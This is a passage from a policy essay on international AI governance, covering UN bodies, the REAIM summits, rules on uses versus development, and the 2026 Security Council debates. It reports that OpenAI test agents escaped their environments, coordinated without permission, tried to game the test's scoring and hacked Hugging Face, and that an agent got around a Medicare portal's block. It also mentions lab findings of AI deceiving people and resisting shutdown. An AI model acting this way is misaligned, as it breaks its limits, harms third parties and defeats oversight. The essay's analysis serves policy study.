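Resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, covers military AI more broadly, including systems that sort intelligence or advise commanders. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to these systems and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which is probably why only two states objected.

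The same two governments had started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign. None of the three texts is binding. Poor relations between Washington and European governments may explain part of the drop in support, so it isn't clear how much was due to the declaration's content.

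### Why the UN's AI bodies stay out of military matters

The General Assembly confined both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to the "non-military domain" when it set their terms in resolution 79/325. The limit, which the Global Digital Compact shares, probably reflects a bargain. Governments with advanced armed forces did not want a new forum looking into their weapons, and leaving defence out made it easier for the Assembly to adopt the resolution without a vote. Many states also think the disarmament bodies should handle military uses. In the Geneva talks, for example, India warned against parallel mandates and sets of rules.

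The limit causes trouble because military and civilian users often rely on the same frontier models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Office workers and students also use these companies' general-purpose models. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

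Suppose the company in country A sells its model to A's army as well as to hospitals. The Scientific Panel could report on research into the model's general abilities, such as finding flaws in software, since those matter to civilians, but it could not assess what the army does with them. If the army uses the model to recommend targets and an officer approves each strike, the Geneva text on autonomous weapons may not apply either, because it concerns systems that can select and attack targets without a human operator stepping in. So an AI system could influence who is killed in a war without being covered by either set of talks.

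A government could also use the limit deliberately, by placing a training project under its defence ministry and arguing that the whole project was military. The UN's AI bodies would then have no mandate to discuss it. The more strategically important a model is, the more attractive this would be.

### National security stakes and the stage of a rule

How much national security a government thinks it would give up is a better guide to whether it will accept a rule than whether the rule covers development or use. States accepted resolution 78/265 without a vote, although it mentions testing civilian systems before release, while thirteen years of work on a military use have produced no binding rule. The comparison is imperfect, because the resolution's paragraphs on testing were too weak to burden any state much. The distinction between development and use also mattered somewhat in Geneva,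 where references to design and development disappeared while rules on use survived. Still, the states that wanted those references removed included two with very large arms programmes, which fits the security explanation.

Blinding lasers, however, show that states can agree to prohibit a military weapon, even one close to deployment. In 1995 the parties to the same convention, under the same consensus rule, adopted a protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Militaries had a real interest in such weapons, and both the United States and China had developed portable lasers that could damage eyesight. The United States, Russia and China later joined the protocol.

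What the ban on blinding lasers allowed is evidence that the stakes were low, independent of the fact that states agreed to it. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can also injure eyes. They gave up only a narrow type of weapon that few of their plans depended on. The US and Chinese presidents also gave up little when they stated in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, since neither government wanted to hand those decisions to a machine.

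Autonomy is harder to give up because it is a function that armies can add to drones, ships and missiles. The expert group considered defining autonomous weapons by what they are designed to do, as the laser protocol does, but decided against it. Its chair recorded that a system's capabilities are what matters. A definition based on capabilities is harder to evade, but it covers many more weapons that armies want to keep. A frontier model has even more uses, so limiting its capabilities would affect both a government's military plans and its economy.

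## Would rules on uses be enough without rules on development?

Governments are reluctant to limit what AI models can do, and they might not need to if rules on uses could deal with every serious risk. The shortage of international rules on development would then be a much smaller problem. Several governments and well-known computer scientists have preferred to regulate uses, and they are probably right for most everyday harms.

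### The case for regulating only uses

The harm a model does depends on what someone uses it for. A model that invents a detail does little damage in a summary of a novel but may be dangerous in a summary of a patient's records. In a white paper of March 2023, the British government therefore proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers argued that a chatbot for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps diagnose patients. Later that year, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act because they thought the risks lay in applications, but the EU added them anyway.

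A person or organisation is usually in charge of each use of AI, and existing institutions often have authority over them. A medical regulator can test a device that reads scans without knowing how its model was trained. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, wants American agencies to apply existing statutes to AI and to learn about actual risks through pilot programmes and time-limited permissions. It also wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on how companies design and train models.

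Rules on uses can impose stricter duties on riskier products. AI-Radar's *Regolamentare l'uso dell'AI, non i modelli sottostanti* outlines a scheme in which a consumer chatbot would need little more than a usage policy and a way to flag bad answers, while a safety-critical product would need rigorous testing and continuous monitoring. Products that support moderately risky decisions would need a record of which model they contain and how it performed in key evaluations. Much of that information can come only from the developer, so even this scheme depends on someone having already tested the model.

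Rules on models can also burden research that harms nobody. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in April 2024 that if the law holds the creators of general-purpose tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them (quoted in Willison 2024). He would instead regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. According to *How should AI be regulated?*, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Arvind Narayanan have also argued for rules on uses.

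Rules on models also become outdated quickly. Two years after a model just crosses California's compute threshold, developers could match it with a tenth of the compute, at the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cited. The threshold would not cover these later models, though they would be no less dangerous. A rule that vendors must test scan-reading software avoids this problem because it applies whatever model the software uses.

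### Where rules on uses come too late

Some harms are hard for anyone but the developer to prevent. Ritchie goes further in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that only developers can mitigate certain harms, so only rules on models can deal with them. Ritchie's examples are models that start sexual conversations with children, that help someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, or that escape human control and cause damage on their own.

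Others besides the developer can reduce some of these risks. A company that offers a chatbot to children can filter its output, and a bank can improve its security. But each of them would have to find the same flaw separately. If five thousand businesses build products on one model, the developer can protect all their customers by correcting a dangerous behaviour before release. Under a law that covers only the businesses, each of the five thousand would have to make its own correction, and most of them can't change the model.

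Publishing a model's weights removes most of the ways to correct a mistake later. People can run the model on their own machines, where the developer has no account to suspend and no record of what they ask. They can also train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. If the developer publishes a safer version, a criminal can keep using the old one.

Open weights are useful because universities and small firms can study and adapt a model without the developer's permission. But that freedom also makes publication irreversible, so release is the last chance to apply a safeguard to every copy.

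The AI-Radar article draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argues that because released models spread at almost no cost, rules on them would penalise companies that comply while others evade the rules. This is a good argument against trying to recall models already in circulation, but not against testing a model before anyone can copy it.

### A medical product and an open-weight model

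Asking who could have stopped a specific harm makes it easier to see which kind of rule would help. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research institute LawAI, considers model developers as well as the firms that deploy applications, the platforms that support them, and the end users.

In the earlier example, a hospital in country C bought a product that misread scans. Doctors could have double-checked its readings, and the hospital could have tried it on old scans with known results, but the vendor was best placed to catch the errors. If C had required the vendor to test the finished product on patients like C's own, the errors would probably have been found before any sale. Rules on development would have added little, because developers mainly evaluate frontier models for dangerous general abilities and can't test them with every scanner in every hospital.

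If the developer updates the underlying model after C has approved the product, the product may get worse even though the vendor has changed nothing. C can require the vendor to stay on the approved version or repeat the tests, which gives the vendor a reason to demand notice of updates in its contract with the developer. C's rule on use would then influence the developer a little, provided the vendor is an important enough customer.

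Suppose a developer in country A publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and a gang uses it to rob a bank in country C. Robbing banks is already illegal, so another rule against this use would add nothing. The gang ran the model on its own computers, so no firm deployed it. The website that hosted the weights could remove them, but the gang would still have its copy. C's banking regulator could have required stronger defences, which may be enough for ordinary theft, since a bank can absorb losses and repay its customers.

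Rules on uses would not be enough if a model helped someone release a dangerous virus. Punishment would come after the deaths, and no regulator can prepare every possible victim the way it can prepare a bank. The rule most likely to prevent this would require the developer to test the model for such abilities and forbid it to publish the weights if the results are bad enough.

Even that rule has a gap if it binds only developers in A, because a company elsewhere may publish an equally capable model some months later. The delay would still be useful if governments used it to strengthen their defences. But a rule covering every country with capable developers would do much more than a rule in A alone.

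### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This case involved no downstream use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was one the company had built for internal research and did not intend to release. OpenAI was running a difficult cybersecurity test to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need in products. The agents were meant to work separately, without open access to the internet, but they got out of their test environments, communicated with one another without permission, and looked for help with the test on other companies' systems.

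OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. This extra work did not help them cheat, because OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not make the check they were trying to satisfy.

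The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied into a public dataset. They also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the incident on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. After the incident, it isolated the model's weights and delayed some of its training.

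A rule on uses would not have applied to anyone, because no customer had the research model and Hugging Face was not using it. Rules on testing might have helped, and OpenAI's account suggests which ones. An internal team had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The company also monitored much of its training and internal coding by reading the models' written reasoning, but it did not monitor the tests in question this way.

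OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A duty to monitor such tests, and to stop them when an agent leaves its environment, could therefore have prevented the break-in. This is uncertain because OpenAI made these estimates with hindsight, and the agents escaped from an environment it had already tested.

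Outsiders have had to rely heavily on what OpenAI chose to show them about how its agents hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that began weeks earlier and that OpenAI missed. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, and they would need access that a law on how hospitals or banks use AI would not provide.

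OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Someone could then set such agents loose on purpose, with no developer monitoring them.

### The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

A smaller incident had already occurred on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal blocked some requests, and the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

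The Australian government called the impact of OpenAI's Medicare breach minor. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent involved lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the intrusion seems to have come from the company's internal research and not from a customer using a product. Australia had plenty of authority over how its own agencies used AI, but that authority didn't extend to setting conditions for an American company's research.

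It did not know about the intrusion for almost three months. OpenAI discovered the intrusion around 11 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. In October, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring such notifications, which they acknowledged were still at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

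On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 under which a regulator would oversee security controls during both development and deployment, evaluate models independently and impose penalties. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the plan also includes mandatory assessment of open models. The details could still change. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is only that the government "consider" making reports mandatory.

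Australia can put some pressure on OpenAI, a partner in a large data centre project that was awaiting government clearance in September, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But Australia's earlier rules on technology companies have angered the Trump administration, and a country with a smaller market would have less to bargain with.

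### Liability, security law and rules on companies

Someone could accept all of this and still oppose rules on models, because other laws may reach a developer's internal work. Hacking is already a crime, for example, and Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thinks Australia should prosecute OpenAI. But hacking offences usually require intent or knowledge, which an AI agent can't legally have. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie says prosecutors would have to prove fault by the company itself, which is very difficult if it neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. By November the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

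Australia is considering an offence that would avoid this problem. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a company would commit the offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Civil liability can work similarly. If developers have to pay for damage, they have a reason to monitor their tests. Legislators don't have to specify how, which is an advantage when the technology changes so quickly.

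Liability works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the developer. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find out what its agent had done in Australia, and the government learned of it only because the company chose to report it. Damages may also be too small, because a minor intrusion leads to a small payment even if it reveals a serious danger, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay.

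Security law could require better isolation and faster reporting of breaches, but that would address only part of the problem. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) as of security. Better isolation would not change what agents try to do when they find a gap in it. Reporting duties can also be unclear. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the scope of that duty depends on one disputed definition. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office.

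A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) argues instead that a law on frontier development should apply to large AI developers, not to particular models or uses. US regulators already supervise many insurers and financial firms in this way because their risky products change quickly. Such a law would answer much of Howard's objection, since it could exempt university laboratories and start-ups. It would also have suited the Hugging Face case better than a rule that applies when a model is released, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

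A law limited to large developers would miss a small firm that produced a dangerous model, perhaps by further training weights that a larger company had published. Supervising how a company trains and tests its models is still regulation of development, so this proposal is a better way of doing what the uses-only side opposes.

### Which risks rules on uses can reach

Rules on uses work best when a person or firm other than the developer controls how a model affects people, a government has authority over that person or firm, and people can recover from a mistake. Biased hiring software meets all three conditions, since the government can order the employer to stop using it and to compensate the applicants. So do wrong decisions on welfare benefits and most faulty medical products. A country can handle these cases under its own law, with the guidance and training that international bodies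 already offer.

Rules on uses are harder to enforce against fraud and ordinary cybercrime, because the offender may be anonymous or abroad. Police cooperation and better defences can still keep the losses tolerable, even if the offender uses an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

Rules on uses cannot address harm from a model that only its developer has. They also can't reliably prevent a small group from using published weights to cause mass deaths, because the group would ignore the rules and would need to succeed only once. For both risks, somebody has to act while the developer still controls the model. The developer's own government can require that, but people in every other country share the risk without having a say in the decision. They therefore have the most to gain from an international agreement on development, but it would require the governments with the most to lose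 to accept its limits.

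## What has the United Nations done about frontier development?

Countries that share the risks of frontier development but do not control it all have a seat at the United Nations. Since 2023 the UN has commissioned expert advice on AI, created a scientific panel and a forum for member states, and discussed dangerous models in the Security Council. Much of this work directly concerns development, but none of it has produced a rule that companies must follow when they train, test or release a model.

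### What the Advisory Body proposed in 2024

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023 to consider how the world should govern it. The body's 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics from countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

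The UN's AI Advisory Body recommended seven new bodies or arrangements, which Guterres listed and endorsed in the UN's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*. A scientific panel would assess the evidence, and a dialogue would bring states together. A fund, a training network and a framework for data would help poorer countries build their own AI. An exchange would make technical standards compatible, and the UN would have a small AI office. None of the seven would have had authority over AI developers.

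The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one. Its members wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce. They did not define "more serious", so two governments can disagree about whether the same incident justifies creating one, which is roughly what happened in September 2026.

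States have set up the panel and the dialogue, but the fund is still a proposal. The UN also supports a training network, which had 27 centres in five regions by November 2026, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

### How the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue work

The General Assembly set the terms of both bodies in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing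 country.

The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, though it had let the earlier resolution pass without a vote.

The Panel's main task is to produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It analyses existing research rather than running its own tests, and it has no right to demand records from companies. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could therefore report that no known method reliably keeps an AI agent inside its test environment, but it could not recommend that governments forbid testing agents until such a method exists.

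The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners, share experience and discuss cooperation. Its co-chairs write a summary afterwards. In 2027 the co-chairs are also to consult governments about common understandings on priority areas, which would contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue cannot adopt a treaty or set a standard. If states wanted to negotiate either, the General Assembly would have to give the Dialogue a new mandate or create another forum.

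The Panel's term lasts until 2029, but the Dialogue's future is less certain. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which policy experts noted that the Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

When states agreed to create the two bodies, Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British research institute, considered them a symbolic triumph but expected them to be mostly powerless, according to Semafor's *UN Security Council meets to discuss AI risks* (2025). She was right about their legal power. But a body without legal power can still change what governments consider urgent, and the Panel began trying to do so in July 2026.

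### What the Panel has reported

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, which its members wrote in about a month and a half. A fuller report is due in 2027. The preliminary report covered seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, but the parts on frontier models received much of the attention.

They found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lagged behind. Development was also very concentrated. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%.

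Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel and led the *International AI Safety Report*, said in UN (2026) that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI. His co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that AI systems in laboratories had deceived people and resisted being shut down. Such experiments often use contrived situations, so they are better evidence that a model can deceive people than of how often it will.

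Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic UN transcript of the launch. She explained that when 40 people from different backgrounds must agree, the most disputed claims need the most evidence and the group moves towards the centre. The need for agreement makes the findings harder to dismiss as alarmist, but it also means the Panel may recognise a new danger later than some of its members do. The figures in its first report ran only to May 2026.

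The Panel responded faster to the incidents of that summer. On 21 September it published a thematic brief, a shorter study it can issue between annual reports, on AI agents and loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described the Hugging Face intrusion.

A real intrusion is stronger evidence than a laboratory scenario because nobody designed it to test whether agents would misbehave. But one incident cannot establish how often such intrusions happen, or whether another company's models would do the same. When Guterres welcomed the brief, he encouraged frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the Panel, according to WAM (2026). Without their cooperation, the Panel will mostly learn what companies have already made public.

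### Is the Panel independent?

The UN describes the Panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution. But in July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues wrote in the title of a Tech Policy Press article that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

The membership rules protect the Panel from some kinds of pressure. A government cannot recall a member whose findings it dislikes, and the limit of two members per nationality prevents any country from filling the Panel with its own scientists. But AI researchers often have past or present links with the companies that fund much of the field, and disclosing a link does not remove its influence. Members who want their terms renewed may also care what the Assembly thinks of them.

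The co-chairs' other roles create a different problem. Bengio told reporters in July that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. In a September speech, he asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI. A scientist may hold political opinions, and he published the speech on his own website, but a government that opposes licensing can now cite it when disputing the Panel's findings. The damage may be small, since critics of the UN would probably have found another reason to dispute them, but the Panel would be easier to defend if its co-chairs spoke less often about policy.

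The ban on recommendations also has a drawback. At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. He pointed out that the US government had just withdrawn and then restored access to two of Anthropic's models. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role. Ressa added that states would do the prescribing the following week at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but the Dialogue had no power to prescribe anything either.

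### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members took part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Attending was a gain for those countries, since most earlier AI forums had not invited them.

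States discussed four subjects: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Frontier development fell mainly under safe and trustworthy AI. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser sent by the United States, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

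Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, said every country had the right to choose its AI products and nobody should force it to take sides (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides*). He wanted countries to work through the UN and give more help to those with less capacity.

The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. The submissions came from people who chose to write, so they do not reliably measure what companies or researchers worldwide think.

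Most of the governments host no frontier developer, which explains their ranking. A rule on training would give their own regulators nothing to do, whereas computing power or trained staff would help them immediately. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has cited a World Bank finding that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to digital incidents, while low-income countries have six.

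Capacity-building and safety can also support each other. A government with its own evaluators could test whether a model works safely in its national languages, and would be harder for a company to mislead. But money spent on scholarships or data centres would not necessarily pay for evaluators. If the Dialogue follows the governments' first choice, it may spend most of its limited time on subjects the UN already handles and little of it on how companies build the most capable models.

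### The Security Council from 2023 to 2026

The Security Council could in principle do more than discuss AI, because it alone can require states to act. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea's president chaired a third in September 2025. At the first meeting, China's delegate said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

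These debates ranged widely. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), France convened the first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it.

France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. A European diplomat gave Reuters another reason, that interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war. If the Council accepted either argument, it would have a basis for finding a threat to the peace, but the meeting was a briefing and ended without such a finding or a resolution.

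*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* made the most demanding requests. Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as safe to deploy. They would also have to report all security incidents, using a definition and a reporting system shared between countries. He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down.

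It is hard to prove that a system is safe to train before it exists. A developer could present results from smaller models and show that it had isolated its computers properly, but new abilities sometimes appear only during training. Bengio has also said that nobody knows how to guarantee that AI will follow instructions. If licensing required such a guarantee, no company could train a frontier model today, which some people would welcome. A licensing authority that wanted training to continue would have to define an acceptable level of risk, which Bengio did not do in his speech.

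**Sam Altman**, chief executive of OpenAI, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. This resembles Bengio's test, but it leaves open who would judge the evidence. Altman asked governments for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

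Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that states start with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Verification would be the largest change because it would require access to a company or its computers. The ban would add less, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits its members from making such weapons with any technology.

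Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done in an incident. He also warned against frightening the public. He argued for more open-source AI, which could conflict with Bengio's proposal because a licensing authority would probably have to restrict some open models.

### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he now called "superintelligence". Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". Kratsios had made the same argument to the Council in 2025, before agents broke into any of these systems.

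His main reason was democratic. He said American representatives would regulate for the American people, and other governments should do the same for theirs. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he also argued that regulators cannot govern a technology they do not understand, so UN bodies should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. He denied that rapid progress was a reason to pause development or put it under new international institutions.

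Kratsios did not reject all oversight of AI. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he cited government work with developers on testing new models, arrangements for fixing software vulnerabilities, and existing laws against harmful uses. Trump gave a more competitive reason in his speech to the Assembly, saying that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that whoever won in superintelligence would win overall.

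The argument from democracy is strong for rules inside a country, because voters can remove the legislators who wrote them, but weaker when one country's company affects another country's people. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare intrusion. Australia could legislate at home, as Kratsios advised, but that would not give its voters a say in the American rules that apply to OpenAI's research.

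China took nearly the opposite position on the UN's role. In May, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said China supported a central role for the UN in AI and wanted the Panel and the Dialogue to advance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. In September he told the Council that states should give development and security equal weight, and called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

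Much of his speech was about access and trade. dpa-AFX reported that he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to preserve their technological lead and pressing other countries to join exclusive groups. He said this harmed smaller countries and would divide technical standards, make systems incompatible and endanger global security. He said AI should be a shared asset and not a game for the rich. He supported open-source development and said large technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight.

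These reasons also suit China's interests. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies would benefit if other governments felt free to buy their AI. Many developing countries share the same concerns, so China's interest does not make the reasons wrong. A central role for the UN could mean anything from more conferences to inspectors, and regulation and emergency response would not necessarily let outsiders examine Chinese developers' models. China is also building an organisation outside the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026.

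Britain and France were more open to international rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France's Barrot called for an international framework (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). But the United States or China could veto any resolution that Britain or France proposed.

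### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Council met, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement that addressed frontier development more directly. They were responding to reports of AI systems that had got around safeguards in tests and entered real computer systems without permission.

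The signatories made three requests:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain scientific expertise.
- **UN members** should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability agreed in advance.

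Asianet Newsable (2026) quotes these passages. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the possible institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. In the text, states are asked only to explore an institution, and "enable verification" could mean providing tests or expertise for others to use rather than running the powerful inspectorate that the comparison suggests.

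The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They included two Finnish leaders, the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from this first list. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had joined, according to Gill (cited in Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

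The Call is a non-binding political statement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency, defines no thresholds and establishes no testing regime. The Call asks for "mandatory" testing, but companies can only promise to test their models, and it takes a government to require it. The signatories could pass such laws at home, but most of the leading developers are based in countries that did not sign.

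The wording also leaves a gap, because a duty to test before deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test, and might have encouraged more such tests. Independent evaluators could have helped if they had examined the test environment as well as the model. Other governments might have learned what went wrong through the shared reporting in the second request.

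AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that the Call would take too long. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that companies would carry on undisturbed during years of negotiation. He wanted the EU and the United States to start enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking now, and to punish violations with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

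He is probably right that enforcement could start sooner. But the Medicare case suggested that prosecutions would be difficult, and European law mainly applies to companies that do business in Europe. Governments can also enforce existing law while exploring a new institution. The objection is stronger against governments that sign the Call and then do nothing at home.

### The Bridgetown summit and the one-year framework

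Guterres welcomed the Call in September. On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. There he asked states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

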